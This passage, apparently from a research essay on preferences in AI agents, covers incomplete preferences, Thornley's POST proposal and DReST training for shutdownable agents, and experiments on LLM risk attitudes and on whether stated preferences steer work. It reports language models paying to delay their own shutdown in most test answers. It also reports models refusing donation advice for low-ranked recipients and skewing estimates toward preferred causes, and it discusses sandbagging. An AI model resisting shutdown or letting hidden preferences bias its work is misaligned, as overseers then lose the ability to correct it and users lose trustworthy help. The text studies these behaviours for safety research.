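Petersen replies that one run doesn't reveal a ranking. An agent offered the kayak, the kayak with 100 dollars, and the horse may take the horse today and the kayak with the money tomorrow. If we inferred from the first choice that it prefers the horse, we would predict the second choice wrongly. The gap in the agent's preferences is defined by what it was willing to choose at the start, and following through on one plan doesn't change that.

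Both can be right because they concern different data. Choices from a single run may fit a utility function while choices pooled from many runs fit none. The pooled choices are needed to forecast how a model will treat thousands of users, and the single run to predict what one agent will do after a bad start.

Unexpected offers are harder for Petersen's position. Suppose an agent picks the horse over the kayak with 100 dollars, believing this to be its last choice, and is then unexpectedly offered the plain kayak. To avoid ending up with something worse than it could have had, it must refuse, so its earlier choice in effect makes it rank the horse above the plain kayak. Petersen accepts that this can happen but proves a limit. If the options fall into classes, with every pair inside a class ranked and every pair across classes unranked, the agent can always choose arbitrarily among at least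 as many options as there are classes. For instance, the best kayak option and the best horse option stay unranked however many unexpected offers the agent receives.

Many ordinary gaps don't meet this condition. If adding a million dollars to the kayak would settle the choice between it and the horse, then the kayak with the money is comparable to both the kayak alone and the horse, which are not comparable to each other, so the options don't divide into separate classes. Another of Petersen's results covers this case, but it protects only options that are unranked against each other and that no option beats.

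### Gaps as a design aim

Thornley wants developers to create gaps in AI agents' preferences to keep the agents from resisting shutdown. An agent with almost any goal might resist, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) sets out a theorem that Thornley published in 2024. Under six assumptions about preferences and planning, if an agent prefers what it expects to happen when its shutdown button isn't pressed to what it expects when the button is pressed, it will reliably try to prevent the press. If it has the opposite preference, it will try to cause the press.

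An agent with complete preferences avoids both only if it is exactly indifferent between the two prospects, which is rare. A preferential gap, unlike indifference, survives small improvements to either prospect.

Thorstad doubts the theorem shows that shutdown is a serious problem. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when he asks. An agent could likewise prefer to keep running unless people want it to stop, so whether it resists shutdown depends a good deal on what it believes and how much it respects people's wishes.

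*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. The agent should prefer good work to bad work when both trajectories are the same length, and should have no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths. Trajectories of each length then form a separate class, which is the structure Petersen's limit requires.

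Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies a property called Neutrality, which means that the agent never accepts worse results to make one shutdown time more likely than another. Suppose a model is writing a legal brief that will score 3 if shutdown comes early and 9 if it comes late, and the chance of a late shutdown is 35 per cent. By spending time on a script, the model can raise that chance to 75 per cent, but the scores then fall to 1 and 7. A neutral agent would not spend time on the script, because the brief would be worse at either shutdown time, even though the expected score would rise from 5.1 to 5.5.

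This refusal depends on the extra conditions as well as the gaps. An agent with only the gaps might go either way, just as a committee would disagree about the script if one member wanted a late shutdown and another wanted an early one. In Petersen's account of an earlier version of the proposal, the agent does not mind when probability moves from one shutdown time to another. It then considers only what it would give up to use the script, and refuses.

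### Training models to lack a preference

The training method is a reward function called DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent attempts the same task several times without being able to tell the attempts apart. In attempt number i, its reward is

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × (score / best possible score for the chosen length),

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, n is how often the agent has already chosen this length, and k is the number of lengths available. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the longer one in its first two attempts. In the third, the multiplier is 0.9 for the longer length and about 1.11 for the shorter. An agent that can't tell which attempt it is making does best by choosing each length half the time and doing its best work at either length.

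In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley and colleagues (2025) first used this reward on simple agents that collect coins on a grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) applied it to neural networks and found that the trained agents split their choices between lengths in grids they had never seen. The agents also collected a larger share of the coins available at their chosen length than conventionally trained agents, by 11 per cent with one training algorithm and 17 per cent with another.

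The researchers then trained four language models on 2,048 prompts. A typical prompt offers an early shutdown with a brief scoring 5 or 3, and a late shutdown with a brief scoring 9 or 7. The models should choose the early 5 and the late 9 equally often, and avoid the weaker briefs. In October 2026, the team reported that the order of the options had partly caused some earlier results with language models. They reran the experiments with larger models, put the options in random order, and had the models reason before each answer.

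The table compares DReST with conventional training, which rewards the score alone. Randomness is the entropy of the choice between lengths, which is 0 if a model always chooses the same length and 1 if it splits evenly. The estimates use eight answers, so they would average only about 0.90 for an even split. The other columns give the share of answers in which the model pays to delay shutdown, as in the example with the script. In the low-gain test, paying raises the expected score by at most 0.6.

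| Model | Randomness: conventional / DReST | Pays to delay: conventional / DReST | Low-gain test: conventional / DReST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 / 0.80 | 87% / 68% | 71% / 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 / 0.76 | 98% / 93% | 91% / 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 / 0.65 | 86% / 66% | 76% / 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 / 0.88 | 94% / 75% | 93% / 71% |

DReST changed how the models choose between lengths. Their choices stayed almost as random when the researchers kept the options in one order, and they still avoided the weaker briefs nearly every time.

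Cullen and colleagues count any random choice as a lack of preference, which includes indifference, but the training target fits only a gap in preferences. Suppose an agent splits evenly between the early 5 and the late 9, and also between an early 3 and the late 9. If its preferences were complete, it would have to be indifferent between the 5 and the 3. But it always picks the 5 over the 3, so its preferences are incomplete. The test prompts vary the scores, so high randomness across them suggests this pattern, although the published averages don't show how choices within a single pair of options change as its scores change.

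The models are still far from Neutrality. In the main test, all four accept a lower score to delay shutdown in about two thirds of answers or more, which a neutral agent would never do. They accept a lower score to bring shutdown forward in less than 3 per cent of answers. If each answer came from a randomly drawn ranking that favoured long trajectories half the time and short ones the other half, the two rates should be similar. The models seem instead to have learned to choose at random between definite shutdown times, while still largely following the expected score when the shutdown time depends on chance.

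Thorstad objects to the aim itself. If pressing a button lets an agent work longer and collect many more coins, an agent with POST still presses it only half the time, and the loss grows without limit as the extra coins increase. The usefulness measure in these experiments omits this loss because it compares each run only with the best run of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this, but hope developers will use such agents where the agent cannot simply choose its shutdown time and can then work normally. Nobody has yet tested that part of the proposal experimentally.

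### What a gap in a language model would show

If a researcher tests an ordinary model with small improvements and several wordings and finds a wide gap in its preferences, the complete class theorem and Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms don't apply to it. Anyone who argues that the model will come to maximise expected utility then needs a separate reason to expect the gap to close.

The gap wouldn't show whether the model loses anything. A model that chooses at random at every offer will sometimes give up the 100 dollars, but one that keeps what it has, or takes into account what it turned down, never will. These models could give identical answers when a researcher asks about each pair in a new conversation. The DReST experiments don't distinguish them either, because each prompt involves a single choice.

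Suppose a researcher runs a sequential test in which A+ is the job of sorting 40 words, A is sorting 60 words, and B is converting some temperatures. The researcher has already found that the model prefers A+ to A and has a gap between B and each of them. The model starts with A+. The researcher offers B in exchange and, if the model accepts, then offers A for B. The prompt lists both offers from the start, and the model does the job it holds at the end. In some conversations where the model ends up with B, the researcher adds an unannounced offer of A++, the job of sorting only 20 words, which is chosen so that the model also has a gap between it and B.

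| How the model handles the gap | Ends with A+ | Ends with B | Ends with A | Swaps B for A++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin at each offer | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Keeps what it has | 100% | 0% | 0% | Never holds B |
| Refuses anything worse than it turned down | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Draws one ranking per conversation | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The last column separates Petersen's agent from one that acts on a complete ranking within each conversation. A model that drew a ranking with B on top will keep B, while one with a gap in its preferences may accept A++, since A++ is better than everything it gave up.

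Two comparisons would help interpret the results. In one, the model starts with B in a new conversation and the researcher offers A. It should accept about half the time. In the other, the model starts with a job of sorting 100 words, exchanges it for B, and is then offered A. Since A is better than the job it gave up, the rule permits A, so the model should again accept about half the time. If it refuses here too, it is probably sticking to its latest choice. The test doesn't need many conversations. If none of 100 ends with A, the true rate is very likely below 3 per cent, far from the 25 per cent that coin tosses would produce.

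The researcher should also repeat the test with the first trade deleted from the prompt, to see whether the model avoids the loss only when it has a record of giving up A+.

If a model does end with A a quarter of the time, training on tasks with budgets would penalise that outcome, and the model could change in two ways to avoid it. It could come to rank B against the other jobs, as the coherence argument predicts, or it could learn to refuse any job worse than one it was offered earlier, as Thornley expects of agents that keep their gaps. Measuring the gap again after training would show which change had happened.

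## Whether a ranking that passes the test guides what a model does

Suppose a model's choices contained no cycles and no gaps in any context, so that one utility function represented them all. We could then predict which of two outcomes the model picks when asked to choose. But we could not infer how it chooses between gambles, how much more it prefers one outcome to another, or whether it acts to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly.

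Suppose a model ranks a kayak first, a horse second and cloud storage third. It can have the horse for certain, or toss a coin for the kayak or the storage. If we write the utilities as 10, 2 and 1, the coin toss averages 5.5, which is more than the horse's 2. If we write them as 10, 9 and 1, the coin toss still averages 5.5, which is less than the horse's 9. Both sets of numbers represent the same ranking, so the ranking doesn't determine the choice.

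### From a ranking to expected utility

To predict such choices, we need the model's preferences over lotteries, which must satisfy independence and the Archimedean axiom as well as completeness and transitivity. We can then measure the horse's utility by setting the kayak's utility at 1 and the storage's at 0, and finding the lottery between those two that the model considers exactly as good as the horse. If that lottery gives a 60 per cent chance of the kayak, the horse's utility is 0.6. By independence, we can replace the horse with this lottery inside any larger lottery without changing how good the larger one is. A 50 per cent chance of the horse, with the storage otherwise, must then be as good as a 30 per cent chance of the kayak, with the storage otherwise, so the model should prefer it to a 25 per cent chance of the kayak.

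Preferences over lotteries can meet all of Debreu's conditions and still violate independence. Suppose an investor scores each gamble by its mean minus one fiftieth of its variance. Ten dollars for certain scores 10. An even chance of 30 dollars or nothing scores 15 − 225/50 = 10.5, so the investor prefers the gamble. Now suppose a coin toss first decides whether the investor gets the chosen option or nothing. The certain 10 dollars becomes an even chance of 10 dollars, which scores 5 − 25/50 = 4.5. The gamble becomes a one-in-four chance of 30 dollars, which scores 7.5 − 168.75/50 = 4.125. The investor's preference reverses, which violates independence, so no expected utility function fits these preferences, even though the scores rank all gambles completely, transitively and continuously.

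The formula that Buchanan and Foster fitted to portfolio choices, μ − β(σ² + μ²), looks similar but satisfies independence, because it is the average of x − βx² over the possible returns x. They found that all their models were risk-averse, which is compatible with maximising expected utility. An agent that maximises expected utility is risk-neutral only in the special case where it maximises expected dollars.

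### Newer models and expected value

Mazeika and colleagues tested for expected utility by adding lotteries to their list of outcomes, such as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. They compared each lottery's fitted utility with the average utility of its prizes, and the difference was smaller in more capable models. The difference was also smaller in these models for uncertain events with no stated probabilities, such as a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028. However, the sizes of these utilities come from the Thurstone model's assumptions about noise. Some agreement is also easy to achieve, since any model that places a lottery between its best and worst prizes will be roughly right.

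In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured attitudes to risk directly. In their basic test, a model chooses between a sure number of tokens and a gamble that pays 20 tokens or nothing with equal chances. They varied the sure amount from 5 to 15, asked each question 50 times and estimated the amount at which the model switches from the gamble to the sure amount. A risk-neutral model that gambles at 9 and takes the sure amount at 10 gets an estimate of about 9.5.

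Among OpenAI's full-size models, the estimate rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Newer models' answers also depended less on details such as the answer format and the order of the options. Most of 68 rewordings hardly moved the switching point of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and less stable. Its switching point moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or one at a time.

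*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) shows a similar contrast between generations. GPT-5.2 took the gamble 99 per cent of the time when its expected value was higher than the sure option's, and 3 per cent of the time when it was lower. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 83 and 54 per cent.

Mikaelson and colleagues also placed gambles in 21 settings, from tokens that buy nothing to a teachers' pension fund. The setting shifted GPT-4o's choices away from those predicted from the numbers alone in 10 of the settings, but shifted GPT-5.6's only in the pension fund setting. GPT-5.6 was risk-neutral when the average prize was 10 dollars, but at 10 million dollars it would give up about 8 per cent of the average to avoid the gamble. The researchers left Claude Opus 5.5 out of the comparison because it refused so many questions.

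### A preference or a calculation

A model may pick the gamble with the higher expected value because it prefers that gamble, or because it treats the question as an arithmetic problem. Mikaelson and colleagues examined 13,538 choices that went against expected value, made by an older and a newer model from each of seven families. For 11 of the 14 models, at least 93 per cent of these replies stated an expected value, and that value was rarely wrong. Most older models could therefore do the calculation but followed the story in the prompt instead. The story has less influence on newer models. Among choices that followed expected value, the share of replies that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35 per cent for GPT-4o to 93 per cent for GPT-5.6. A written explanation may not reflect how a model reached its choice, but the choices also changed in the same direction.

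Models had the skill before their behaviour changed, so growing skill alone can't explain the trend. Training seems to affect when a model relies on the calculation. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models and found that those trained to reason chose much like a risk-neutral maximiser of expected payoff, while conversational models did not. Its comparisons of related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains the difference. By contrast, *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) found in a study of 50 models that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty increases risk aversion.

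A model that maximises the expected amount of something does not necessarily want it, as one of the benchmark's settings shows. Out of every hundred decisions, an AI system can make a fixed number without human review, or accept a gamble that sets the number at either 80 or 10. In sample replies, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol turned down a sure 34 because the gamble averages 45. Both models also maximised the expected number of tokens that could not be exchanged for anything, so their choice here does not establish a desire for autonomy. Opus 5 took a sure 14 over the same gamble, and wrote that expected autonomy was not the right thing to optimise.

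A better test would use outcomes without numbers. If a model's choices put the horse at 0.6 on the scale from the storage to the kayak, that figure should predict its choices in new gambles among the three. Because the prompt would state probabilities but no quantities to multiply them by, accurate predictions would be good evidence that the model's own ranking extends to an expected utility function.

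### Working for a preferred outcome

Even an expected utility function might describe only how a model answers when someone offers it options. Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting from a museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. But they were still only answering questions and did not have to do anything to save the painting.

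*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models do better work for outcomes they rank highly. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, first chose between outcomes of four kinds: saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals, and adopting political policies. Utilities fitted to these choices predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 0.944.

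The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a contest and promised that the sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. For each pair of texts, one prompt offered an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and the other an outcome from the bottom third. A panel of three language models picked the better text without seeing what the prompts had promised. The researchers also tried other changes to the prompt:

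| First text compared with second | Comparisons won by the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal for maximum effort, no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer, "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The high-ranked outcomes made no clear difference to the quality of the work for any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Larger gaps in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote essays. The prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better work than a contest with no stated outcome. The models could have done better, because texts written after the appeal for effort were easily better than ordinary contest entries, while texts written for high-ranked outcomes were not.

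The appeal for effort shows that the judges could detect better work, but not that the appeal motivated the models. It made the incident reports about 66 words longer on average, and the judges tended to favour longer texts. It also improved other qualities, such as the depth of argument in the essays. A model could make all these changes because it read the appeal as a description of the text the user wanted. A promised donation doesn't describe the text the user wants, so it would have to work in some other way.

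### Advice, refusals and accuracy

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had five unnamed models compare 72 possible recipients of donations in pairs. The resulting rankings correlated closely (0.91 to 0.92) with rankings that the models gave directly. In separate conversations, the models then advised a user on donations or did tasks that would earn money for one of the recipients.

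The models' preferences predicted which of two recipients they advised the user to support, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. But "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" call for nearly the same comparison, so the models' refusals are more informative. All five models refused to give donation advice more often when it involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83, although nobody had asked them to act on their preferences.

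The effects on performance were small and inconsistent. In one test, the models answered yes-or-no questions about a passage, and each correct answer would help a user win money for a recipient. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one was less accurate, and two showed no significant relationship. In one of the first two, accuracy rose from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred recipients to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred.

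Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks, which required web searches or breaking into practice computer systems. But they compared only the five most and five least preferred recipients, with five runs per task, so they could have missed a small effect. They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so it is unclear whether a model that deliberates would act on its preferences more. They stress that they did not directly measure sandbagging, which is deliberately performing below one's ability.

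### Why the ranking might not affect the work

The ranking may be only a disposition to answer certain questions. A model could learn from its training text which outcomes people usually consider better, and repeat those judgements consistently without them affecting anything else it does. Zhou and Ackerman's main result fits this explanation, and so does the close match between preferences and donation advice. The refusals fit less well, although Slama and colleagues think learned associations probably account for their results.

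Alternatively, the ranking may guide only some kinds of action. Slama and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training may suppress models' preferences when they are helping a user. Preferences might then matter more where a question leaves room for judgement. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the most accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models' estimates still leaned towards the good cause to some degree. The estimate alone decides where this money goes, whereas a better essay only raises the chance of winning by an unknown amount.

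Other experiments find a link between what models report and what they do in some activities but not in others. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models tended to choose, and then carry out, the tasks for which they had, in separate sessions, reported more motivation. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models favoured their own payoff in games more than their answers to preference questions had suggested. The link can also be weak because the questions don't closely match the behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* points out that even in people, broad personality traits predict specific behaviour only weakly.

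The models may also have doubted the promises. It is hard to believe that a sponsor would save 1,000 lives because someone wrote the best essay, and a model that doubts the offer has no reason to work harder for it. Harmful outcomes did lower the quality of the work in the same kind of contest, which is some evidence that the models believed the offers. But a model could react to the mention of a harmful cause without believing that its essay would affect the outcome.

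A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by using the same high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes in three experiments. The first would repeat the giraffe question, but the estimate would decide between two outcomes from the model's own ranking. The second would repeat the writing contest. The third would use a contest with real donations, where the model can check the records of earlier payments.

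| Explanation | Estimate decides a promised donation | Contest with a promised donation | Contest with a verifiable donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition to answer questions | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Guides some kinds of action | Effect | No effect | No effect |
| Promise not credible | No effect | No effect | Effect |

Betley and colleagues' result is some evidence against the explanations in the first and last rows, because a promise alone shifted the estimates. However, they contrasted a good cause with a bad one, whereas most of the low-ranked outcomes in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment were still good, such as saving fewer animals. A model might be biased against bad causes without favouring the better of two good ones.

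### From coherent choices to goals

According to coherence arguments, capable agents will choose consistently. But to conclude that a consistent model has goals, we need evidence that it also acts on its ranking when nobody asks it to compare the options. In Zhou and Ackerman's study, the models' rankings predicted their choices well but had no detectable effect on their writing. A high score on a test of transitivity or expected utility is therefore weak evidence that a model will make plans to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest.

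Failing the test also doesn't show that a model lacks goals. A coding agent might try one approach after another until a program works, yet prefer a kayak to a horse, a horse to cloud storage, and cloud storage to a kayak. No utility function would represent all its choices, but "get the program to work" would describe its goal on the coding task well.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences that look misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern. This is reasonable if the worry is that a model will make an effort to pursue them. It is less reassuring when people leave decisions to a model, because its answer then determines what is done. If a company's software orders from whichever supplier the model names, a bias in the model's ranking affects every order, whether or not the model is motivated by anything. Much the same is true of donation advice when users follow it.

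A model would give stronger evidence of a goal if it promoted the same outcome by different means, without being told to, and did its assigned task less well as a result. For example, a model that ranks one charity above another might bias its estimates in that charity's favour, spend more steps on work that benefits it, and pass up a better score to help it. If a single ranking predicted all three behaviours in separate conversations, it would be much harder to dismiss the ranking as a habit in how the model answers questions.
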